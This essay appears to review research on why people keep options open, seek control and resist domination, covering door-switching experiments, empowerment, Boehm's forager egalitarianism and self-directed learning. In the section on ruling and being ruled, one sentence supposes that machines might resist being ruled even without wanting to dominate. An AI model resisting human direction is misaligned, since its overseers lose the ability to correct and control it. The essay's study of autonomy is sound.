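Shin and Ariely (2004) ran almost exactly this test in *Keeping Doors Open*. In their computer game, participants had 100 clicks and a choice of three doors. Each click inside a room paid a small random sum, and moving to another room used up a click without paying anything. All three rooms paid an average of 3 cents a click, though the payments varied more in some rooms than in others. In half the conditions, all the doors stayed available. In the others, a door shrank with each click made elsewhere and disappeared permanently after 15 such clicks unless the participant clicked on it first.

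The 157 participants switched rooms 7.47 times on average when the doors were permanent and 16.70 times when they could vanish. They might have been trying to find out which room was best, so in a second experiment, some of the 105 participants were told that all the rooms paid the same on average. These people switched less overall, but the threat of losing a door affected them about as much as everyone else. In a third experiment, with 86 people, charging some of them an extra 3 cents per switch hardly changed the effect either.

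A fourth experiment, with 91 people, examined why participants kept doors from vanishing. Some could bring a vanished door back with a single click, in one condition for free. Losing a door then removed no option, so anyone who wanted only flexibility should have let the doors go. They still switched 10.38 times on average, compared with 6.06 for people with permanent doors and 12.76 for people whose doors vanished for good. Shin and Ariely concluded that people switched more to avoid the unpleasantness of losing an option than to stay flexible. Each condition had only about 18 people, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

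This is evidence about the mechanism and does not rule out option value as the function. Selection could have led people to protect their options by making the loss of an option unpleasant, just as pain leads them to protect their skin. But people dislike losing most things, including mugs and money. If this general aversion explains the results with the doors, keeping options open may be just a by-product of it.

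Later experiments suggest that people are more sensible about keeping doors open than these results imply, because they let options go once they can tell that the options are bad. Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms gave the same average reward, people whose doors could vanish typically still had four to six open at the end. When some rooms gave five times as much as others, they kept only one to three open.

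Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, argue that the habit of keeping options open suits a world where food runs out. An animal that eats from one bush will soon need another, whereas someone learning the violin does better to stick with it. They had 63 students play in three imaginary casinos where the machines did not change, but told them that the machines in one paid less the longer a player stayed, those in another paid more, and those in the third stayed the same.

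When students believed the casino's payoffs would stay the same, the threat of losing rooms raised the number of switches from 5.5 to 8.9. The increase was largest when they believed payoffs would fall as they kept playing, as the foraging argument predicts. Switching still increased when they believed that staying would pay more and more, so the habit seems to adjust only partly to circumstances.

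### Making things that make more things

The doors experiments concern options that people already have. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked at whether people also try to create new ones. They analysed data from 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game that starts with water, fire, earth and air. Players combine two elements at a time and sometimes get a new one, up to a total of 720. The players were unpaid and tried an average of 158 combinations.

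Some elements are much more useful than others. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 further elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads only to a UFO. Brändle and colleagues called an element empowering if it led to many others, a simpler measure than channel capacity. They compared each combination that players tried with a random one the players could have tried. The choices depended more on empowerment (coefficient 0.38) than on a preference for seldom-used elements (0.22). Players were also more likely to continue after making an empowering element, while success by itself made them slightly more likely to stop.

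Players can only favour useful elements if they can guess which ones will be useful. To test this, the researchers built two smaller versions of the game with the same underlying structure. One kept the familiar names and pictures (97 players), and the other had scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" (98 players). The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the familiar version and about zero (−0.05) in the scrambled one. So players were using what they knew about the world to predict which elements would open up possibilities.

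It is less clear that the players wanted possibilities for their own sake. An empowering combination is by definition a successful one, and when the researchers compared only equally successful combinations, the coefficient fell to 0.08. A more basic problem is that the game consists of collecting elements, so someone who wants to collect 720 of them has a practical reason to start with the ones that lead to many others. Since nobody stops the players from doing anything, the game can show an interest in options but not reactance.

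### An innate need for control

In *Born to Choose*, Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) argue more broadly that people have an innate need for control, which they satisfy by choosing. Part of their evidence comes from other species. Pigeons and monkeys prefer an option that leads to a further choice over one that does not, even when the expected reward is the same and choosing again takes more effort. Rats release stress hormones and develop stomach ulcers when restrained, even painlessly. Zoo animals pace less when they get access to another part of their enclosure.

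Similarly, four-month-old babies who have learned that their own movements produce a reward become upset when the connection breaks, even if the rewards keep coming. In adults, too, the striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards, responds more strongly to money that follows a choice than to the same amount received without a choice.

The evidence from pigeons and babies makes it unlikely that the desire for control is only a Western habit, but it is weaker evidence about function. Leotti and colleagues suggest that control is rewarding because it protects people from stress, but this doesn't explain why a lack of control is stressful. Some of the examples also have simpler explanations. Rats, for instance, may find restraint stressful because it feels like being caught by a predator.

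*Born to Choose* also treats autonomy and control as largely the same, a view Deci and Ryan reject. The baby has lost control over an outcome, but nobody has told it what to do.

*Choice seeking is motivated by the intrinsic need for personal control* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2022) reports a more precise test of whether people like choosing even when they gain nothing by it. Participants could either pick one of two images themselves or accept one picked by the computer. The better of their two images paid out exactly as often as the computer's, and they had already learned which one it was. They picked for themselves in 64 per cent of trials. This hardly changed when both of these images paid out every time, although choosing then gained them nothing and carried a small risk of clicking on the wrong image. In a second experiment, people were indifferent only when the computer's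 image paid out about 17 per cent more often than the better of their own.

Choosing had no option value here, so these people were not calculating it correctly. They may have liked choosing because a liking for choice evolved when choices were usually useful, much as people like sweet drinks that contain no sugar. But that liking could have evolved for other reasons, and the experiment doesn't show which.

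### Calculation and rules of thumb

A sceptic might argue that people need no special drive to keep their options open. A forager who wants berries and can reason will keep a second patch available when that is worthwhile and abandon it when it isn't. Theorems about power-seeking similarly show that ideal agents can favour states with more options without valuing options as such. On this view, people want options as a means to other goals, and there is no need to propose an evolved desire for options themselves.

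The usual reply is that the calculation is too hard. An agent with five possible moves can make 3,125 sequences of five moves and nearly ten million sequences of ten moves. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the standard way to calculate empowerment as too slow for a robot to use while it is operating, and proposes an approximation. Real foragers also have to consider weather, rivals and their own future hunger. A simple dislike of losing options might work nearly as well as the full calculation, with much less effort.

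A drive to keep options open can beat calculating whether to keep each one, but only if options are useful most of the time. Suppose that keeping the second patch open takes effort worth 1, perhaps for chasing away birds, and that working out whether news will arrive in time takes effort worth 0.5. If news arrives eight times in ten, a forager who always keeps the patch open gains 1 on average, while one who works it out first gains 0.7. If news arrives only four times in ten, the first forager gains nothing and the second gains 0.1.

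The reply also doesn't explain why people would use this rule of thumb rather than another. Foragers could save even more effort by following whoever found berries last year, an example of what Simon called docility. And people do seem to calculate to some extent, since they gave up doors that were clearly worse and switched more when they expected a room to run down. The evidence fits a mild bias towards keeping options, which people correct when they know better, rather than anything as insistent as hunger.

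### Reluctant choosers

People often avoid choosing, which is hard to explain if they have a drive to choose. Leotti and colleagues describe an experiment in which shoppers choosing from 6 jams were more likely to buy a jar than those choosing from 24 or 30, and were happier with what they bought. Many people also ask a waiter what is good or let a doctor decide on their treatment.

Much of this is compatible with option value, which depends on having options, not on enjoying the decision. In a survey of 823 people about healthcare, also described in *Born to Choose*, 95.6 per cent said having choices was extremely important, but only 30.3 per cent said the same about making them. A patient who lets a doctor decide saves the effort of deciding and keeps nearly all the options, because the patient can still object, ask for a second opinion or walk out.

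Large assortments are not a serious problem either. A third berry patch adds only 1.25, so a forager should ignore it if comparing it with the others would use up 1.5. The twenty-fourth jam adds even less, so it is even less likely to be worth comparing.

But if having options is what people value, they should not have cared who picked the image in Munuera's experiment. They gave up money just to pick it themselves, whereas most people in the healthcare survey did not think making choices was extremely important. Perhaps people enjoy choosing when it is easy and they are unlikely to regret it, and prefer only to have the choice when it is difficult. That seems plausible, but it describes people's feelings and does not follow from option value.

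### Neighbours and fallen trees

Empowerment is calculated the same way whether a person or a thing limits someone's options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), for example, defines a person's empowerment in the presence of a robot by averaging over the robot's actions, which makes the robot part of the environment. A fallen tree and a neighbour's fence that keep a forager from the same berries would therefore reduce the forager's empowerment by the same number of bits, although most people would be angrier about the fence.

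One possible reason is that neighbours, unlike trees, may go on to take away more options. If a forager has three patches and a tree blocks the way to one, the expected value falls from 8.75 to 7.5, a loss of 1.25. If a neighbour takes the patch instead, and there is an even chance that they will take another before the berries ripen, the expected value falls to 6.25, twice the loss. Other people also have reasons to take options away. Salge and colleagues note that some situations resemble zero-sum games, in which one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it.

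This would help explain why the prospect of further orders mattered so much at Duke. But it makes the option account hard to distinguish from defence against exploitation, since both explain the reaction by what the other person will do next. It also implies that a river that floods one more field every year should make people as angry as a neighbour who fences off one more field every year.

Unlike option value, reactance also depends on how a restriction is imposed. A ten o'clock curfew removes the same options from a teenager whether the parents explain it kindly or enforce it with guilt. The Flemish survey suggests that the guilt matters more than the rule, but this evidence is indirect because clear rules are not always strict. Experiments on decision rights, in which people can pay to keep control of a decision, come closer to separating the effect of losing an option from the effect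 of having someone take it away.

Anger may also depend on what the forager can do about the loss. Shouting may get a neighbour to take down a fence, but it won't move a tree. If anger does depend on this, option value could explain why people want the path back, but something about dealing with other people would have to explain their anger.

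## Resisting domination in egalitarian foraging bands

A neighbour who fences off a berry patch takes away an option and also shows that he thinks he can decide where other people pick berries. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999) argues that people in nomadic foraging bands watch constantly for this kind of behaviour and stay roughly equal by acting together against anyone who tries to give orders. If humans lived like this for long enough, anger at being ordered about may have evolved because it stopped anyone from becoming the boss.

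### From apes to bands

Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who also studied wild chimpanzees, wanted to explain a pattern noted by his colleague Bruce Knauft. Great apes have hierarchies, and so do kingdoms and modern states, but in Knauft's reconstruction, humans lived in small bands without rulers for a long time in between. It would be strange for a species to lose its inclination toward hierarchy for perhaps millions of years and then suddenly regain it.

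Boehm argues that people inherited, and never lost, tendencies to dominate others, to submit to anyone stronger, and to resent being dominated. In a group of apes, the strongest usually get their way and the others submit. Subordinates sometimes form an alliance against a bully, but according to *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, such alliances are typically small and short-lived.

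Humans became better able to act on their resentment. Language let them gossip, find out that everyone else was tired of the same bully, and agree on what to do about him. Weapons made physical strength less important. Boehm cites the anthropologist James Woodburn, who observed that Hadza men in Tanzania carry lethal hunting weapons and can kill someone they fear, with little risk to themselves, by ambushing him or attacking him in his sleep.

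A hypothetical example shows why weapons matter. Suppose a bully takes 2 units of food from each of ten households. Anyone who confronts him alone and unarmed can expect 10 units of harm, so nobody will. If all ten households confront him together and share the harm, each loses 1 and saves 2. But each household would rather let the other nine do it, so the coalition may fail. If an armed ambush lowers the expected harm to 1.5, a single angry man has enough reason to act.

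Boehm calls the outcome a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which a group's rank and file act together to keep any individual from dominating them. He regards it as a real hierarchy in which the weak control the strong. This would explain why ordinary hierarchies came back. People had wanted to dominate all along, and some succeeded wherever the rank and file could no longer stop them.

The theory can explain reactance only if band life also rewarded people who resisted. In the coercion game described earlier, a target lost 3 by obeying and 5 by refusing. Suppose that when the rest of the band supports a refuser, the demander backs down and the refuser loses nothing. Refusing is then better than obeying if the band supports refusers more than 40% of the time. Resentment, which was of little use to apes, could therefore have become useful to humans who had friends to support them.

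Boehm writes more about how bands punish bullies than about how they reward people who resist. *BOEHM*, a summary of his theory from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, describes the probable result of this punishment as selection for altruism and against antisocial aggression. Such selection could work against reactance. Someone who loses his temper at every request is hard to live with, and a band that gets rid of hot-tempered people will also get rid of some who only wanted to be left alone.

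### From ridicule to execution

Boehm's best-known example comes from the !Kung of the Kalahari, also called the Ju/'hoansi. A hunter who has killed a large animal must come home quietly and say that he saw nothing much. When the others go to fetch the meat, they complain that he has dragged them all that way for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told the anthropologist Richard Lee that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of himself as a chief and of everyone else as his servants, so the !Kung call his meat worthless. "In this way we cool his heart and make him gentle," the healer said. The owner of the first arrow that hit the animal has the right to hand out the meat. Men often trade arrows, so the owner may not have been on the hunt.

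This hunter has not given anyone an order. His neighbours are reacting to what his success might lead to.

When somebody tries to take charge, people may laugh at him. A Hadza man tried to persuade others to work for him, and they thought it was funny. Among the Paliyans of India, some men invoked the gods to support their leadership in a crisis, and the others mocked both the men and the gods. People may also ignore a leader. A Bihor hunting party in India paid no attention to an influential shaman who knew little about hunting.

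Shunning is harsher, because a band may have only 30 to 50 people. The anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with an Utku family in Arctic Canada as their adopted daughter. By Utku standards she behaved too assertively, and the band shunned her for three months. Bands can also send people away or leave them behind. An older Aranda man in Australia who tried to take over other people's ritual rights had to stay away for several weeks. The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent.

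The last resort is to kill the offender. Boehm found reports of such executions from the Arctic, Australia, Africa and elsewhere. The Netsilik of Arctic Canada killed a shaman who had begun to dominate them. The Iliaura in Australia handed over a man who was "very quarrelsome and strong in magic" to another group that was seeking revenge. Bands often ask a relative of the offender to do the killing, so that no other relative will feel obliged to avenge him.

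Executions are weaker evidence for a love of autonomy than they might seem. Many of the people whom bands killed had murdered more than once, and people would want to stop a murderer even if they were happy to take orders. Laughing at a man who wants to be chief is more relevant evidence, because all he has done is try to lead.

Boehm's collection is also not a representative sample. He estimates that he covered about half of the ethnography available in English or French, favouring the better accounts, and he had to read scores of works on foragers to find a few dozen usable reports. These reports show that people on several continents punish upstarts, but not how often upstarts succeed. At least one seems to have succeeded for a while. Early visitors to Greenland described a powerful shaman who had killed repeatedly and whose neighbours treated him with great respect. Boehm guesses that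 somebody eventually acted against him, or that Greenland was an exception.

### Ruling and being ruled

SIUE's summary gives the maxim behind Boehm's theory as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated". This combines two desires that a person could have separately. Someone who only disliked being ruled would ignore a chief's orders but would not want to be chief, and a band of such people would hardly need sanctions. Boehm thinks real bands need constant vigilance because their members usually have both desires.

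Evidence is mixed on whether people in egalitarian societies want higher status. The Arapaho of North America expected their chiefs to be humble at home, and one anthropologist reported that the chiefs hated this. Among the !Kung, however, few people were eager to become headman. They may have lacked ambition, or the position may not have appealed to them because it brought no power and obliged them to be generous.

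In many bands, men refused orders from each other but gave them to their wives and children. When a visiting scientist asked about chiefs among the Ona, foragers in Tierra del Fuego, an Ona man replied that they had many: "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." So people can hate being ruled without objecting to rule in general. The women presumably disliked taking orders too, but they had less power to refuse.

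The Duke students, who reacted so strongly to a bossy note, were all women, which is a difficulty for any account in which reactance evolved from politics among male hunters. One possible reply is that daughters also inherit traits from their fathers. Another is that women had their own reasons to resist domination, inside and outside the household.

Even if machines lacked a desire to dominate, as some claim they would, they might still resist being ruled.

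### Acting alone and walking away

People can resist domination without a coalition. In 1994, David Erdal and Andrew Whiten used the term counter-dominance for resistance to being dominated. They objected to Boehm's talk of a reversed hierarchy because a group in which everyone prevents everyone else from getting ahead is better described as having no hierarchy.

Counter-dominance requires only enough people who refuse to be pushed around. They don't need a plan or a shared ideal of equality. This makes counter-dominance closer than reverse dominance to reactance, which the Duke students showed with nobody to back them up. Reverse dominance also requires people to care when a bully picks on someone else.

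Woodburn drew attention to an even simpler form of resistance, leaving. He studied foragers with what he called immediate-return economies, who store little and soon eat what they find. According to the summary of his work in *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025), everyone in such a society can get food and materials directly and learn the necessary skills without owing anything to a teacher. A would-be ruler therefore has nothing to withhold, and anyone he bullies can move to another camp. People should leave when they would lose less by leaving than by obeying or refusing.

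Mobility makes it easy for nomads to escape a bully, but they have a reason to leave only if they mind being bullied. Some earlier anthropologists thought that nomads' circumstances could explain their equality without any special dislike of being ruled. They pointed out, for example, that people who move often cannot accumulate much wealth. P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reprints parts of Boehm's 1993 article, in which he replies that equality also occurs among herders and gardeners, who live in very different circumstances. In his book he adds that the Tolowa and Coastal Yurok of North America lived in permanent villages and stored food, yet kept their leaders weak. Woodburn, too, thought that people maintained equality on purpose.

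Thomson and colleagues looked for such efforts in 666 observations from ethnographies of four African forager groups. They found six practices that help maintain equality, including moving camp, sharing food and making decisions by consensus. In the three groups closest to Woodburn's immediate-return type, people also formed coalitions against anyone who acted superior. So individual and collective resistance can occur in the same society. But they chose African groups because these are among the most egalitarian. When they first looked at 400 paragraphs about foragers worldwide, they found more descriptions of hierarchy than of equality, though their search terms may have skewed the result.

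Thomson and colleagues also describe parents in some egalitarian societies who give their children tasks but accept that they may refuse. A teenager who is free to refuse might have little to rebel against when asked to do the dishes.

### Why help someone else's victim?

Confronting a bully on behalf of someone else is dangerous, so it is not obvious why selection would favour it. Gavrilets (2012), in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, built a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, group members differ in strength and repeatedly find food, which another member may try to take. The owner and the bully each fight or back down, depending on their strengths and on inherited thresholds for fighting. If fighting does enough harm, weak owners come to give up their food without a fight and strong individuals have most of the offspring, as in groups of apes.

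Gavrilets then added a bystander to each dispute, with an inherited threshold for joining in on the victim's side. The bystander gets none of the food and may get hurt, so helping brings no direct benefit. Any benefit must come from the way food affects reproduction:

$$w_i = \frac{R_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j R_j^{\beta}}$$

Here R is the amount of food an individual has and w is its share of the group's offspring. If β is greater than 1, an individual with twice as much food has more than twice as many offspring. In that case, moving food from a weak individual to a strong one reduces everyone else's share of the offspring.

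For example, suppose β is 2 and three individuals have 4, 4 and 6 units of food. The first has 16/68 of the offspring, or 23.5 per cent. If the strongest takes 2 units from the second, they have 4, 2 and 8, and the first one's share falls to 16/84, or 19 per cent, even though it still has all its food. The first therefore benefits from preventing the theft if doing so uses less than about half a unit. In a group with seven more members who have 4 units each, the same theft lowers its share only from 8.9 to 8.2 per cent, and it benefits from preventing the theft only if doing so uses less than 0.2 units. Helping should therefore evolve more easily in small groups.

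Gavrilets's simulations, which used 200 groups with a standard size of ten, confirmed this. Helping also evolved more easily when β was large and when individuals could judge each other's strength accurately. The most demanding condition was that allies had to be much stronger together than apart. In the model, the strength of a coalition of n members is their average strength multiplied by n to the power α, and helping evolved only if α was about 3 or more. At α = 3, two allies have eight times their average strength, whereas adding their strengths would give only twice the average. Such a large advantage seems unlikely when two people wrestle a third, but is more plausible if the two have spears. Gavrilets also expects the effect to be stronger if several individuals can help.

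When helping evolved, bullying became much rarer but did not disappear. For this to happen, helpers did not need to be related to the victims, expect favours in return or care about their reputations.

The model explains opposition to bullies better than it explains reactance. The helper benefits because the strongest individual ends up with less, so the motive that selection favours could be closer to envy than to a love of freedom. But help from bystanders also makes it safer for victims to resist. The simulations partly fit this, since strong helping went together with greater respect for ownership.

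### How egalitarian were ancestral societies?

Boehm assumes that humans were basically egalitarian until about twelve thousand years ago. The main evidence for this, as *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* explains, is that recent foragers are more egalitarian than farmers. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that recent foragers are a poor guide to the past. Farmers and industrial societies have occupied many of the best places to live, such as fertile river valleys, so the remaining foragers often live where it is hard to accumulate wealth.

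Contact with farmers and states has also changed how foragers govern themselves. In the 1950s, !Kung leaders in one area had no power to coerce anyone, but by then neighbouring herders had controlled !Kung territory for decades. A 1928 report said that !Kung leaders had considerable influence and suggested that they inherited their position.

Singh and Glowacki list examples of foragers in 34 regions who moved around relatively little. In 17 of these, there is evidence of substantial inequality in wealth, status or power. The Calusa of Florida lived mainly on fish and other aquatic food, but had a hereditary ruler who collected tribute from 50 to 60 villages. Only two of the 17 examples are more than 11,700 years old, so the case for inequality in earlier periods is mostly indirect. Foragers tend to settle down and become unequal where food is plentiful and predictable, and people were systematically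 collecting shellfish by about 160,000 years ago. It is reasonable to suspect that some of them had chiefs, but archaeologists cannot confirm this from shells alone.

In *Farewell to the childhood of man*, Wengrow and Graeber suggest that foragers between 40,000 and 10,000 years ago deliberately switched between hierarchical and egalitarian arrangements, which would explain why some of them had grand burials. In a 2021 book, they went further and questioned whether the term "egalitarian society" has a clear meaning.

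In a more recent example of temporary authority, military societies on the North American Plains enforced order during buffalo hunts. People who accept strict discipline for the length of a hunt evidently do not resent all authority. This fits Deci and Ryan's view that people can obey and still be autonomous if they agree with the reason for obeying.

*Whither dominance?* doubts that anyone can settle the question, because behaviour leaves almost no fossils. But the theory does not require every ancestral society to have been egalitarian. Suppose others support a refuser seven times in ten in a band, but one time in ten under a chief. With the payoffs used before, refusing loses 1.5 on average in the band and 4.5 under the chief, while obeying always loses 3. If people's ancestors lived under both conditions, selection should have favoured those who resisted when they had allies and submitted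 otherwise. That would fit both Boehm's view that people are ambivalent about hierarchy and the evidence that reactance fades once resistance is pointless.

### Equality and self-interest

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, document inequality among even the most egalitarian foragers in seven areas, including leadership, gender, social connections and reproduction. They find that people in these societies do not consistently prefer equality. They therefore propose to call a society egalitarian if circumstances allow most people to secure their own resources, status and autonomy. On this view, relative equality results from many people looking after their own interests.

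This definition gives autonomy a central place and makes equality look more like Erdal and Whiten's counter-dominance than a shared moral project. But it takes for granted that people want autonomy, so it cannot explain why they do. It also leaves open who counts among "most people". In their 2026 commentary *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou welcome the focus on self-interest but point out that not everyone can use the same means of protecting it. A mother with small children and few relatives elsewhere may find it hard to leave a camp where someone bullies her. Everyone may be free to speak when a group makes a decision, but others may listen mainly to older people or those with powerful relatives.

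In *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025) tested whether the Hadza, who share food widely, want equality for its own sake. They asked 117 participants to divide food, in private, between themselves and another member of their camp. Participants started with either more or less than the other person, and could give food or take it. Many earlier experiments only let people give, which is not how sharing usually works in a Hadza camp.

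Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026) reports that when participants started with more food than another person, 40.9 per cent gave some away and 30 per cent took even more. The remaining 29 per cent or so left the division unchanged. When participants started with less, 58.8 per cent took some of the other person's food, and many took more than they needed to make the shares equal. The most common choice overall was to take everything.

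So participants minded having less much more than they minded having more. The Hadza can still end up roughly equal because of demand sharing, in which people who have less insist that others give them some. The experiment was about food and nobody gave orders, so it is only indirect evidence about domination. But it suggests that a society can be fairly equal even if its members would happily take more than their share, just as Boehm thinks a band can be free of rulers even if many of its members would like to rule. Participants with more exposure to other cultures were more willing to accept having less, so what people will tolerate seems to depend partly on experience.

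Demand sharing is hard to reconcile with the idea that band life favoured reactance. Someone who resented every demand would be angry much of the time in a Hadza camp, and the others would think him stingy. Perhaps people tolerate these demands because they can make them too. If so, a drive that evolved in bands should make people resent one-sided demands, not demands in general. A parent who tells a child to do the dishes but never does them should provoke more reactance than one who takes turns.

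### Which came first

Egalitarian bands might have created the dislike of being dominated, or resulted from it. Boehm's own theory implies that the dislike came first, because people would not have formed coalitions against bullies they did not already resent. He suggests that an ape ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, living in Africa 5 to 7 million years ago, probably already formed such coalitions.

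If the dislike of being dominated predates egalitarian bands, its original function cannot have been to keep them egalitarian. It more likely protected weaker animals from exploitation by limiting what stronger ones could take from them. Egalitarian bands would be a later consequence, made possible by language and weapons. Evidence from other animals about how old the dislike is could help test this.

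Alternatively, bands may have become egalitarian for other reasons, such as scattered food that kept people on the move and weapons that made bullying dangerous. A dislike of being dominated could then have evolved because it helped people do well in such bands. If so, this dislike should be much stronger in humans than in other apes, and people should be especially sensitive to equals who act like superiors. The !Kung practice of insulting a successful hunter's meat fits this account well. Teenagers' resistance to their parents fits it less well, because many bands accepted authority only in the household.

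Band life could also have strengthened an existing dislike of being dominated. Doubts about how equal ancestral societies were weaken this version less. Egalitarian bands would probably have had to be common for a very long time to create a new drive, but people often getting away with standing up to a bully would have been enough to maintain or strengthen an old one, and that can happen even in a group with a chief.

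## Learning faster by choosing for oneself

The dangers of being dominated may explain why people refuse orders, but not why they want to direct their own actions when nobody is interfering. A toddler who drops a spoon from a high chair, waits for someone to pick it up and drops it again is finding out what she can do, not resisting a bully or protecting an option. Perhaps people learn more from actions they choose themselves.

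In 1918 the psychologist Robert Woodworth wrote about behaviour whose only reward is the "pleasure of being a cause" (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). Twenty years later, the leading theory of motivation was Clark Hull's, which explained all motivation as an attempt to reduce uncomfortable states such as hunger and thirst (Psych Web, *Competence motivation*). Robert White objected in 1959 that animals and children explore and play most when they are fed and safe. He proposed effectance motivation, a drive to affect one's surroundings that is satisfying in itself, and thought its function was to build competence. Children have to learn far more than they would if only hunger and fear motivated them, and they have to start practising skills before they need them.

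Effectance differs from autonomy. A soldier who fires a cannon on command has a large effect but no say in whether to fire it. In Deci and Ryan's theory, effectance is closer to the need for competence than to the need for autonomy. Effectance can explain autonomy-seeking only if people learn better when they choose their own actions.

### Seven tests or three hundred

A simple calculation shows how much a learner can gain by choosing what to try. Suppose a potter wants to know, to within one percentage point, how much sand she can mix into her clay before the pots crack. The answer could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. She first makes a pot with 50 per cent sand. If it cracks, she tries 25 per cent next, and if it holds, she tries 75. Each pot halves the remaining range, so after seven pots the range is 100/128, or about 0.8 points.

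A second potter has to use clay that someone else has mixed at random. Her best guess is the sandiest mixture that held. This guess is off by more than a point only if none of her pots fell in the one-point band just below the cut-off. Each pot has a 99 per cent chance of missing that band, and the chance that all of them miss it does not fall below 5 per cent until she has made 299 pots. The general formulas are:

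$$n_{\text{chosen}} \ge \log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{random}} \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

Here n is the number of tests, ε is the acceptable error as a share of the range, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error. To find the cut-off to within a tenth of a point, the first potter needs 10 pots and the second needs about 3,000. Guessing the middle of the remaining gap would help both, but for an error of one point the first would still need 6 pots and the second about 150.

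The calculation assumes that there is a single, fixed cut-off, that every mixture is equally easy to try, and that pots never crack for other reasons. If one result in ten is misleading, the first potter has a 48 per cent chance of getting seven correct results in a row. Making five pots of each mixture and going with the majority raises this to about 94 per cent, but takes 35 pots. Halving the range can also be dangerous. For example, someone testing how much of a strange plant is safe to eat should not begin with half the largest possible dose.

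Choosing one's own tests can even be worse than learning from random examples. Suppose pots crack if they contain more than 30 per cent sand, but also if they contain less than 10. The first potter, who chooses each mixture, tries 50, 25, 37.5 and so on, finds the upper limit, and never makes a pot with less than 25 per cent sand. The second potter, whose mixtures are random, has about 30 pots with too little sand among her 300 and will almost certainly notice the lower limit. Choosing also loses its advantage if random examples are plentiful and take no effort to get, or if the learner chooses tests badly. People don't always choose the best tests. Markant, Settles and Gureckis, in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, found that people faced with several possibilities prefer tests that decide between two of them to tests that would help with all of them.

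This calculation has a more serious gap as an explanation for a desire for autonomy. An apprentice who watches the first potter make her seven pots learns the cut-off as quickly as she does. The benefit comes from well-chosen tests, no matter who chooses them.

### The same data for someone else

Psychologists can test whether choosing itself helps people learn by giving one person's chosen examples to someone else. Gureckis and Markant (2012) explain this method, called a yoked design, in *Self-directed learning*. Because both people see the same examples, the examples alone cannot explain any difference in what they learn. However, the difference may arise because people who have no control are less engaged or less prepared for the next example, rather than from choosing itself. The examples may also suit the chooser better, because people choose tests to check their own hunches. For instance,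 a potter's apprentice who suspects that the kiln is too hot will not find out from seven pots with different amounts of sand.

Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, ran a yoked experiment, which MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, later repeated online. Participants saw drawings of television antennas that varied in size and angle, and had to learn which of two channels each one received. As with the pots, the answer depended on a cut-off, for example in size. Some people designed 96 antennas and saw which channel each received, while others saw 96 that the computer generated at random. Among the 52 participants in the repeat, those who designed antennas were better at classifying new ones, by 0.73 standard deviations. The original study found a difference of 0.47.

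MacDonald and Frank then ran a larger experiment in which some people saw the exact antennas someone else had designed. These people also did worse than the designers, so seeing well-chosen examples was not enough. Designers learned more if their antennas were close to the cut-off, as we would expect from the potter's method. When the channel depended on size and angle together, choosing made less difference, and in the original study it made none.

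In another of MacDonald and Frank's experiments, people who first watched and then designed antennas improved more than people who did the reverse, and their designs were more informative. This may be because beginners don't know enough to ask good questions. If self-direction evolved because it speeds up learning, people should therefore be happy to watch as novices and want more self-direction as they become more competent.

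Acting for oneself can also show which of two things causes the other when watching cannot. Gureckis and Markant give the example of a child who notices that a sibling's misbehaviour and a parent's anger tend to occur together. The misbehaviour may make the parent angry, or the sibling may misbehave when the parent is already angry. The child can find out by misbehaving at different times and seeing how the parent reacts, which a child who always obeyed could not do.

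Choosing may help memory as well. *Drinking the waters of Lethe* describes the self-choice effect, in which people remember material better if they chose to study it than if someone assigned it. *Autonomy in learning* found that choosing improved memory in every condition, but less so when people could not predict the results of their choices. That fits the learning account, since people can hardly use a choice to test a prediction if they cannot predict its result.

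### Chosen and imposed actions

People also learn differently from the results of their own choices than from choices made for them. Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014), in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice*, had participants learn the value of six options by repeatedly choosing between pairs of them. For six other options, the computer told participants which one to take. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu (2015), in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, explain that these imposed trials exactly repeated the participant's own earlier choices, so each imposed option had the same record of wins and losses as a chosen one. When participants later picked between a chosen option and its imposed match, they preferred the chosen one in all three pairs that won more often than they lost, but not in the three that lost more often.

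Cockburn and colleagues explain this with a standard model of learning, in which each result moves a person's estimate V of an option's value towards the reward r:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate α determines how far one result moves the estimate. In Cockburn and colleagues' account, pleasant surprises have a larger effect after a free choice. Suppose an option pays 1 six times in ten and 0 otherwise. If all results count equally, the estimate settles around 0.6. If wins count double, it settles around 0.75, so people overrate what they chose. This simple version would also make people overrate losing options, which participants did not do. Their actual model avoids this by including separate brain pathways for learning what to do and what to avoid.

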